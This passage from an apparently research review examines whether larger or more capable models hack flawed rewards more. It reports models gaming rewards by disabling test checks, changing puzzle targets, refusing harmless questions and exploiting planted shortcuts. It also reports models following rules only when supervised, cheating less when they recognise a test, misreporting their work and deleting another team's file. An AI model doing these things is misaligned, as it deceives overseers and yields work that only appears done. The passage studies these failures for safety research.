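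| Raychev and colleagues, thinking judge | 0.6 to 8 billion | After fewer training steps | Highest peak for the largest policy |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | 7 to 32 billion | In no consistent order | Higher |

A larger policy that moves farther per step can peak after fewer steps than a smaller one, even if both peak at the same distance. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose two policies both peak at d = 4.5, one after 320 steps and the other after 130. The second has moved about two and a half times as far per step. It passes its peak after less training, but it is no more prone to exploit the proxy at a given distance.

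It is not known whether this explains the early peak of the 8-billion-parameter policy. The explanation requires larger policies to move faster, but the 6-billion-parameter policy in the 2022 experiment moved more slowly than the smaller one. The surviving KL records from the creative-writing runs can't settle the question, because Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how they had been processed. In the medical experiment, the reference score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest, whose run ended there. These peaks were shallow, so their exact order means little, but they don't support the idea that larger policies always peak sooner.

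KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how hard a policy has optimised. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, which increases KL divergence without any further optimisation, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. Larger and smaller policies may differ in their mix of these two kinds of change. The similar gaps between proxy and gold scores are therefore stronger evidence of equal exploitation than the equal KL divergence at the peak.

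The studies agree more closely about quality. In all four, the largest policy reached a higher peak gold score than the smallest, including the one that peaked near step 130. Choosing a smaller policy to avoid overoptimisation would have lowered that peak. Stopping training in time would have preserved it, but this requires a trustworthy measure of quality during training, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

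## Language-model size when the reward is a programmed rule

Many language models train on a reward that a short program computes, for example by searching an answer for certain phrases or running tests on code. The program stays the same regardless of the policy's size, and for some tasks researchers can compute the true reward with just as little compute. Three studies trained language models of several sizes on flawed rewards of this kind. In one, larger models clearly hacked less. In the other two, the exploit persisted at every size or depended more on earlier training than on size.

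### Refusing harmless questions

Yao and colleagues trained models that take both pictures and text. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. The researchers used models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and at each size they trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the frozen model. The main experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

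The simplest reward depends on the question's risk label and on whether the reply contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

| | Reply refuses | Reply answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky question | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless question | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The program also subtracts 0.01 for each word and adds 0.1 if the reply has more than five words. It doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

A policy that can recognise risky questions earns the most reward by refusing only those, as intended. For a policy that is unsure, let p be the probability that a question is risky. Ignoring the small length terms, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5 on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore earns more than answering whenever p is above one third. In the training data, 36 percent of the questions were risky, so a policy that couldn't distinguish them at all would earn the most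 by refusing every question.

This resembles the matching task, where an agent stopped exploiting once it could tell two states apart. If larger models recognise risk better, they should refuse fewer harmless questions. The hacking rate did fall as model size increased, under this refusal-only reward and under two more complex rewards.

| Parameters | Refusal only | With words from a reference answer | With objects in the picture as well |
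|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under the refusal-only reward, nearly all the improvement came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The difference between 8 and 32 billion was about three of the 320 test questions, which could easily be chance.

The formula may also explain why more than half of the 32-billion-parameter model's replies were still worse than before reinforcement learning, though nobody has tested this. A six-word answer to a harmless question earns 1.54 points whatever its content, while a helpful 100-word answer earns 0.6. A model that recognises harmless questions is rewarded for no longer refusing them, but not for keeping its answers informative.

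The second reward gives less weight to refusals and adds as many as 3 points for using words from a reference answer. It lowered the hacking rate at every model size, and replies improved on average instead of getting worse, but 26.4 percent of the largest model's replies were still worse than before.

The third reward also raises a reply's score for naming objects that appear in the picture and lowers it for words found in neither the picture's list nor the reference answer. This was meant to encourage closer attention to the picture, but a reply can raise its score by naming objects without using them. Hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than with the second reward, and the increase was as large at 32 billion parameters as at 2 billion.

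### When the exploit always pays more

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for near misses and −1 for anything else, regardless of the question. Honest answers can't compete with this exploit at any size, so the two-threshold account predicts that more capacity won't help. The results depended on the training algorithm:

- With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48 and 53 percent at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.
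- With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67 to 68 percent.
- With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different limits on each update, it fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 at 4 billion and 45.5 at 8 billion.

Larger models appeared to hack less when trained with DAPO, but size had no apparent effect on hacking with RLOO. With RLOO, however, the share of replies to harmless questions that were worse than before training rose from 79.5 percent in the smallest model to 86.1 percent in the largest.

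RLOO's constant hacking rate may be a ceiling. A correct refusal doesn't count as hacking, so a policy that always gives the rewarded sentence hacks only on the harmless questions, and its hacking rate equals the share of harmless questions in the test set. A lower rate would mean that training had not yet reached the best proxy score. Larger models may therefore have hacked less under DAPO only because they adopted the exploit more slowly, and they might not have avoided it with longer training.

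All these measurements rely on a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family as those being trained. It compared their replies with reference answers from another Qwen model. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, it may exaggerate the benefit of size. Its instructions also describe hacking mostly as needless refusals and generic replies, so the hacking rate is a weaker measure of other faults.

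### The boat race played in text

Gridworlds avoid this problem because a program computes both rewards exactly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of two boards from the original gridworld experiments, the boat race and the board with a supervisor. The prompt showed the board and listed the possible moves but did not explain the aim. Before training, all four models scored far below zero on both the observed (proxy) reward and the hidden (true) reward.

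In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Both stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead of completing laps. Episodes lasted 50 steps, half as long as in the original, so this loop can earn at most 25 × 3 − 50 = 25 points, and both models came close to that limit.

The study attributes the result to poor exploration, on the view that laps are the better strategy and that training never found them. But laps earn no more observed reward than the loop, so training on that reward gives a model of any size almost no reason to switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of several larger models the study tested without training them on the boards, completed laps and averaged 24 observed points and 48 hidden points.

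Untrained models of the same size can also score very differently. Qwen3-235B-Instruct is the same size as the Thinking version but averaged −20 observed points and −9 hidden points. Allowing it equally long replies didn't help. Prompting it to complete laps raised its scores to 7 observed and 22 hidden, still well below those of the Thinking version, which wasn't given that instruction.

### Behaving well only when supervised

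On the supervisor board, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. These rounded figures put the gap between observed and hidden reward near 15 at both sizes, although *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes it as narrower in the larger model.

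On this board, the 30-point penalty for taking the short path always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the observed reward only when the supervisor is present. Any agent that always takes the short path when the supervisor is absent therefore has an average gap of 15, whatever it does when the supervisor is present.

The rise in both scores suggests what probably changed. GPT-5-mini, which the study tested without training, took the short path in both situations, averaging 28 observed points and 13 hidden points. Without the average penalty of 15, its observed score would have been 43. If the long path takes six extra steps at 1 point each, the possible strategies score as follows.

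| Behaviour | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 28 | 13 |
| Take the short path only when the supervisor is absent | 40 | 25 |
| Always take the long path | 37 | 37 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored about what an agent would score by always taking the short path. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores match those of an agent that takes it only when the supervisor is absent, and an agent that always took it could not average 40. If this reading is right, the larger model had learned to follow the rule only when the supervisor was present. Its true reward was still higher than the smaller model's because it broke the rule half as often.

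The evidence is thin, however. One of the three runs at 7 billion parameters stalled, and cost cut short the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two boards before they converged. Further training might have changed the larger model's behaviour again.

### Cheating at an arithmetic puzzle

Khalifa and colleagues compared eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown-Code, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Training uses only the proxy reward, which the model earns whenever its solution passes the test file.

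Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack when reinforcement learning was their only training on the puzzle. The other six got better at solving the puzzle. One of the two hackers was among the smallest models and the other was among the largest, so this result shows no trend with size.

Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained the six honest models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which showed cheating. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then rose to between 80 and 90 percent during reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. These results suggest that larger models learn to cheat more readily, although Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

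A further experiment weakens that interpretation. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Llama 3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent with all three sets. Its earlier resistance was evidently not fixed by its small size, because the same model cheated often after training on a higher proportion of cheating examples.

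The training method also varied with size. Khalifa and colleagues trained every parameter of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, but only an adapter in those with 7 or 8 billion. The larger models had more parameters in total, but training changed far fewer of them, so this study can't separate the effect of a model's total size from the effect of the number of parameters trained.

Worked examples also affected how the models cheated. In one puzzle, the task was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, tried several sums without success and then changed the target to 175, the result of one of its failed attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples, replaced the checking function with one that accepts anything. When they hacked, the smaller model always changed the target, and the larger one almost always disabled the check.

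For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the cheating examples made more difference than any change of size in these studies. Without them, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning instead of reaching 96 percent, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

### Stronger coding agents and harder games

Many evaluations compare finished models instead of training models of several sizes. Zhao and colleagues did this with SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Their finding that weaker models show larger gaps depends on measuring general ability by scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

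Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and held-out pass rates was close to the share of held-out tests that a model failed, which largely measures skill. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits, and that programs by weaker models had more features that failed to work together.

The gap was larger on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs are complex and some long ones divide easily into parts.

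*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measures hacking more directly. Its games contain planted shortcuts, such as a file with the answer or a bug in the rules, and a program records when a model uses one. The study made three puzzles harder without changing the shortcuts. It allowed two guesses in Wordle instead of six, used seven disks in the Tower of Hanoi instead of three, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hacking rate rose with difficulty in most combinations of model and game.

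In one trace, a model allowed two guesses in Wordle read the game's code and noticed that the program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to exploit this, then found a file with the answer and used that instead. But reading a file doesn't always prove an intention to cheat, because the prompt mentioned the files and did not forbid opening them.

### Difficulty relative to ability

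SpecBench found less apparent hacking in stronger models, while *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more hacking on harder tasks. Both findings can be true if hacking depends on how difficult a task is for the agent attempting it. Suppose a weak agent can solve tasks up to level 4, a strong agent can solve tasks up to level 8, and each cheats only on tasks it can't solve, half the time. The strong agent then cheats less than the weak one on levels 5 to 8, and both cheat more on tasks above their own limits.

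| Tasks, one at each level | Weak agent cheats | Strong agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 10 | 30% | 10% |
| Levels 5 to 14 | 50% | 30% |

The strong agent cheats less than the weak agent on both sets of tasks. Both agents cheat more on the harder set, where the strong agent cheats as often as the weak agent does on the easier set. If people give stronger agents harder work, hacking in everyday use may not decline, even though stronger agents hack less on every fixed benchmark.

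This explanation is incomplete, because models can also use an easy exploit on tasks they are able to solve. In Countdown-Code, the true reward of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B fell as they learned to hack, so they had stopped solving puzzles they could solve before.

Ability was also a poor predictor of hacking across the 12 finished models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate in games where it did not hack, 58.3 percent, and hacked in 9.5 percent of runs. GLM-5.1 had nearly the same win rate, 56.9 percent, but hacked in 25.9 percent of runs. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest win rate, 39.6 percent, and one of the lowest hacking rates, 9.0 percent. The correlation between win rate and hacking rate is about 0.3 across all 12 models and about 0.1 without Gemma.

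Finished models differ in size, training data, reinforcement-learning tasks and the developer's efforts to prevent cheating. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between ability and hacking. A company that trains very capable models may spend more on finding and repairing faulty rewards, which would make those models appear less prone to hacking even if capacity itself encouraged it.

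### The same model before and after reasoning training

Comparing two versions of one model removes the difference in size. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four such pairs, including DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. In each pair, a developer had trained the first model with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to produce the second. The tests covered eight situations, including a sales job with a quota that honest sales could not meet.

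In another test, the model had to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files was empty. The scoring program checked only that each answer had the right form. A model counted as cheating if it invented an answer, such as a summary of an article that did not exist, without mentioning the problem.

The hacking rate was 32 to 170 percent higher after reasoning training in all four pairs. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding tests and 43 percent in the others, possibly because coding problems made up a large share of the models' training. The models did not grow, so more parameters can't explain these increases.

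But part of the increase may come from greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier versions struggled to make progress in the more complicated tests, and a model must be able to operate the tools before it can use them to cheat. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other models.

### The newest models

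In recent tests, rates of reward hacking differed greatly between developers. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that tests models in 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that these two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

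Gray Swan also counts behavior other than exploiting a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but not clearly the same fault as disabling a test. The results are evidence about each developer's whole training method, but they can't show how hacking varies with the number of parameters because the companies don't publish the sizes of these models.

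Successive models from one developer can also differ sharply. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment with a planted shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
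| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but most of the difference appeared when the prompt revealed the test. Across a wider set of planted shortcuts, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. On a programming task, it still exploited scoring flaws that nobody had planted. peralice estimated that the newer model misreported its work and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5.

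These experiments were tentative and took only a few days, and the comparison in the table covers only one environment. They still give a specific reason to doubt that a very low hacking rate on a recognisable test will carry over to ordinary work. The automatic grader was right to report cheating in the Fable 5.2 transcripts, although peralice suspected a grading mistake on first reading them. The model had misstated the numbers its own code used.

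## Separating capacity from training, exploration and prior knowledge

Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so the larger ones started with no more knowledge than the smaller ones. A larger language model, however, usually knows more than a smaller one before reinforcement learning begins, then tries different things during training and responds to reward at a different speed. Any of these differences can change how much it hacks its reward, even if a smaller model could represent all the same exploits.

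Prior knowledge can bias a size comparison in either direction. A larger model is more likely to know how to tamper with a test, which makes hacking seem to rise with capacity, but it is also more likely to know how to do the task, which makes hacking seem to fall. Knowledge also varies greatly among models of the same size. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained three 8-billion-parameter base models on hard mathematics problems. With the best standard adapter for each, Qwen 3 reached 79.3 percent accuracy, Llama 3.1 2.7 percent and Apertus 2.3 percent. Qwen 3's developers had used more than twice as much training text as those of either other model, though the three models also differ in design and in the kind of text used.

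Exploration can also bias the result either way, because training strengthens only what a model tries. If larger models try exploits more often, the extra reward hacking will be wrongly attributed to capacity, as will the reduction in hacking if they try correct solutions more often.

When every model trains for the same number of steps, a faster learner will look more prone to hacking if true reward falls late in training. The faster learner is not always the larger model, since the larger policy in the experiment by Gao and colleagues changed more slowly. But Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of the performance of full training. An adapter of a given size may therefore bring a large model closer to that performance than it would a small one.

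### Adapters on a frozen model

Adapters allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can vary the number of trained parameters while keeping the same pretrained model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the adapter's rank. The adapter has (m + n)r trainable parameters instead of mn (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, a rank-64 adapter adjusts 524,288, and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

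A rank-64 adapter can make any change that a rank-1 adapter can, because 63 of the columns of B can stay at zero. Raising the rank therefore enlarges the policy class without adding prior knowledge. Initial exploration is the same too, since B usually starts at zero and the adapter at first changes nothing. The early speed of learning can also match. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, with a common version of LoRA that divides BA by the rank, the learning curves for different ranks were so close at first that the researchers worried a bug had made their code ignore the rank.

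### How little reinforcement learning has to change

In the same experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full training when Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines had expected this because the reward supplies little information relative to the adapter's size. Marking each answer right or wrong gives at most one bit per answer, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

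Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters by using a handful of coefficients that many layers share. Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on school mathematics problems, while supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with the same number. Thirteen parameters can't store much mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

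Other experiments gave similar results. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for adapters of rank 8 to 128. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each update and recovered much of the trained model's reasoning behaviour. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank 1 was enough for safety training, so a very small update can apparently shift a model's general tendencies as well as its reasoning.

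If a frozen model can already cheat, a small adapter may only have to make cheating more likely. Suppose a model cheats with probability 1/(1 + e^(5 − θ)), where θ is the only trained parameter. Raising θ from 0 to 10 increases the probability of cheating from 0.7 percent to 99.3 percent. A policy class with one parameter is enough here because the frozen model already has the abilities that the exploit requires.

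Training only an adapter does not prevent reward hacking. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used rank-64 adapters on coding problems with visible and hidden tests. Without a penalty for cheating, six of eight runs ended in hacking. Those six passed the visible tests on at least 93 percent of problems, but passed all the tests on only 1.7 percent. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B reached its 96 percent hacking rate when only an adapter was trained. Rank 64 is not especially low, but *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found no consistent difference between ranks 8, 16 and 32 in how readily models learned another unwanted behaviour.

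No published experiment seems to have measured hacking from rank 1 up to full training on the same flawed reward. The evidence that very low ranks would allow hacking is therefore indirect. It is stronger for exploits already encoded in the frozen model than for new ones that would have to be found during training.

### High rank that goes unused

A sweep over ranks would also need care at the upper end. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen 3 8B with ranks from 1 to 256 and measured how many directions each update really used. Their measure, the effective rank, is

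ρ = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the update's squared size that lies along direction i. If eight directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 8. If one has 90 percent and seven split the rest equally, it is about 1.7.

| Nominal rank | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 256 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

Nominal rank grew by a factor of 32 from the first row to the last, but effective rank grew by a factor of less than four. Plotting hacking against nominal rank would therefore greatly overstate how much the updates had broadened.

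In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, the rank-1 adapter reached 79.3 percent accuracy, but accuracy collapsed between rank 64 and rank 128. A rank-256 adapter can represent the rank-1 solution, so the failure came from training rather than limited capacity. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks. Thinking Machines tuned the rate for each rank and saw no such collapse with the same base model, so rank 128 is not a general limit.

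These experiments measured accuracy, not hacking, but a similar collapse could easily mislead a study of hacking. The two *HACKTRACE* runs that did not end in hacking had collapsed. They failed both the visible and hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores was zero.

### A driving planner with two adapters

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) directly compare a large and a small adapter. Their planner proposes a car's path for the next eight seconds. They measured the path's lateral offset, the furthest it strays sideways from the line of the starting lane, on three maps that the planner had not trained on.

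| | Rank-128 adapter | Rank-4 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | About 2.5 million | About 78,000 |
| Training signal | The planner's reward | Copying a teacher's paths |
| Steps | 2,000 | 300 |
| Training scenes | The 24 evaluation scenes | About 60 scenes |
| Offset on the three maps | 24.1, 24.3 and 24.4 m | 6.1, 4.1 and 18.9 m |

The teacher was a weighted mixture of versions of the planner trained for different areas. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute the rank-128 result mainly to the training signal. They add that the reward has maxima with large offsets, and that the high-capacity adapter reached them first.

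The first explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't test the second, because rank, training signal, steps, scenes and learning rate all changed together. A student trained to copy sensible paths is unlikely to find a flaw in a reward it is not trained on, whatever its rank. Isolating capacity would require training both ranks on the reward, with the same scenes and steps and a suitable learning rate for each.

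Another result in the same study makes capacity look less important. Adapters of rank 4 and 8, trained together on the reward for 500 steps, had an average offset of 6.9 metres, compared with 12.4 metres for the planner's default setting. Low-rank training on this reward can therefore work well, though these adapters were also trained on different scenes.

The small adapter's advantage is also less secure than it appears in the table. On scenes from separate stretches of road, its lateral offsets were 18.6, 19.3 and 37.8 metres. Lateral offset is itself a proxy for good driving, and a planner can keep it low by barely moving. Another method in the study achieved a low offset by planning to move only 12 metres in eight seconds, about walking pace.

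### Limiting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited both how many directions the weights could change in and which ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. First they ran a few steps of supervised training on clean data and found the main directions in which each weight matrix changed. During reinforcement learning, they projected every gradient onto the top 1, 5 or 10 of those directions.

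Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. With one clean direction, the proxy reward did not reach that level within 400 steps. With 5 or 10 directions, the model had not started hacking by step 200. The table gives true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured on problems without the loophole. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation are general methods for making training smoother.

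| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| 1 clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

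Two passes take 190 steps by a rough count, so the last column can't show whether the runs with 5 and 10 directions hacked later.

The method does limit capacity, since each update can have at most 1, 5 or 10 output directions. Using one direction also delayed hacking longest, as expected if a tighter limit leaves less room for the exploit. But ordinary rank-1 adapters are just as narrow, and they can learn whatever direction earns the most reward. The clean directions instead come from examples of the intended task, so they supply the training process with information about the true goal that the flawed reward lacks.

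Deng and colleagues did not test whether the same number of random directions would delay hacking as much as the clean ones. If they did, the limit on capacity would be the better explanation; otherwise, it would be the information in the clean data. Projection might also delay the exploit by slowing all learning. The restricted runs reached at least as high a true reward as the ordinary run, which is evidence against a general slowdown, although some of their skill might come from the clean data.

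### What an agent never tries

An agent can't learn an exploit from reward if it never tries it. Suppose two models can both represent an exploit, and training samples 8,000 answers from each before its policy changes much. If the first model tries the exploit once in 10,000 answers on average, it has a 55 percent chance of trying it at least once in that sample. If the second tries it once in 1,000 answers, its chance is above 99.9 percent. A single training run could easily make only the second model look prone to hacking.

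The same applies to the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* argues that the initial competence of language models makes this problem worse. A model that can read the board goes straight for the nearest reward, training reinforces that strategy, and the model stops trying others. The study tried to prevent this with more precise credit for individual moves, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output. The exploration prompts delayed the exploit, but none of the changes prevented it. Making the bonus ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

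This explanation doesn't fully fit the boat race and the supervisor board, because the intended behaviour would not have earned a higher proxy reward in either case, even if the models had tried it.

A board with a correct reward is a better test of the argument. The agent has to reach a goal on an island, and it loses a point for every step. Falling into the water ends the episode, so the agent loses fewer points that way than by wandering without finding the goal. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. In one run, a model with 14 billion parameters found the goal and scored close to the maximum, but this did not happen reliably. The failure shows that early habits can keep a model from a strategy that would earn more, though it isn't reward hacking, because the proxy and true reward are the same here.

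### Families that differ in their readiness to hack

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

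The group then trained models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. The two models were about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS did it more readily. Someone who compared them only by size would have attributed Qwen's lower rate to its extra 12 billion parameters.

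Qwen 3 models are not resistant to hacking in general. In the coding environment of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters hacked at rates of 79.0 and 75.2 percent. *HACKTRACE* also trained Qwen3-14B, one of the sizes that EleutherAI had struggled to get to hack, and without a penalty it cheated at least 94 percent of the time. Exploration may explain the contrast. In attempts that the researchers collected to build their cheating detector, the 14-billion-parameter model had already tried a shortcut 22.9 percent of the time, so reinforcement learning had many examples of cheating to reward.

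Model families also differ in how far cheating spreads to new tasks. After models had learned to cheat at the arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary coding problems. The hacking rate was 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17 percent for the slightly larger Qwen3-8B.

### How far the comparison with overfitting holds

People sometimes describe reward hacking as overfitting to the reward. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Very large networks can memorise more than medium-sized ones but often make fewer errors on new data, so this description does not necessarily mean that larger networks hack more. Many settings of a very large network's weights fit the training examples, and training tends to find relatively simple ones, an effect called implicit regularisation.

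Training on more examples doesn't correct a flawed reward. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and also has a random error of 1 degree, averaging 100 readings cuts the random error to 0.1 degrees, but the average is still 2 degrees too high. Similarly, more examples scored by the same flawed rule help the agent estimate the flawed reward more accurately.

A model that hacks its reward can also pass the usual test for overfitting, which is performance on new examples. The six hacking runs in *HACKTRACE* got their high scores on visible tests for problems that were not in the training set. The models had learned a way of cheating that generalised very well, and it showed up only on a different measure, the hidden tests.

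The comparison works better when the proxy is a reward model. Some of the model's errors come from having too few human preference judgments, and collecting more can remove them. Others come from the raters' biases, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, and more judgments of the same kind will only strengthen them.

Methods designed to improve generalisation have had limited success against hacking. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation only postponed the collapse of true reward. Implicit regularisation could even make hacking more likely in a large network. Copying an answer that the prompt gives away is simpler than solving the problem, so a preference for simple solutions would favour copying.

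## What small experiments can show about large systems

Most of the closely controlled experiments that varied capacity used small environments, such as a simulated highway merge, while much of the concern about reward hacking involves large language models. A small experiment might support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that extra capacity can make hacking worse, that it usually does, or that it will still do so in much larger systems.

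A single case is enough to show that an effect is possible, provided the researchers know the true reward, compare agents that differ only in capacity, and repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance. The blocked ramp comes close to meeting these conditions, although the critic grew along with the policy. Riverraid comes about as close to showing that the opposite effect is possible.

To show that an effect is common, researchers need a representative sample of the proxies and environments people use. Running the merge experiment a thousand more times would not show how often other proxies fail in the same way.

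Testing the claim about scale requires making predictions from small systems and checking them on larger ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this over a modest range in *SimHack*. They trained Qwen3 models on coding problems where a model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to build a simulator of how a reward for an answer to one problem changes the chances of solving or hacking the others. They then used the simulator to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking in at least half of its answers under each of eight training recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, and it ranked the recipes in nearly the right order.

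The simulator made a real prediction across a sevenfold increase in model size, but both models came from one family and faced the same problems with the same loophole. The simulator also started from the larger model's own rates of hacking and solving, measured before training. It predicts when hacking takes over under a given training recipe, not whether larger models hack more.

Another result from a small experiment carried over less well. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about a forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. The more often the model already used the word, the sooner the word appeared in half of the stories. "Midnight" started at 1.6 percent of stories and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.3 percent and took 45. But in the coding experiments,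 a policy that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the halfway point. The two comparisons are not quite alike, since the first is between words within a single model and the second is between policies.

### Nine proxies as a sample

In the 2022 sweep over network sizes, true reward fell with size for five of the nine proxies, or 56 percent. If the nine were a random sample, a Wilson interval would give the range of underlying rates that fit this result. It contains every rate p for which the observed share p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

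|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

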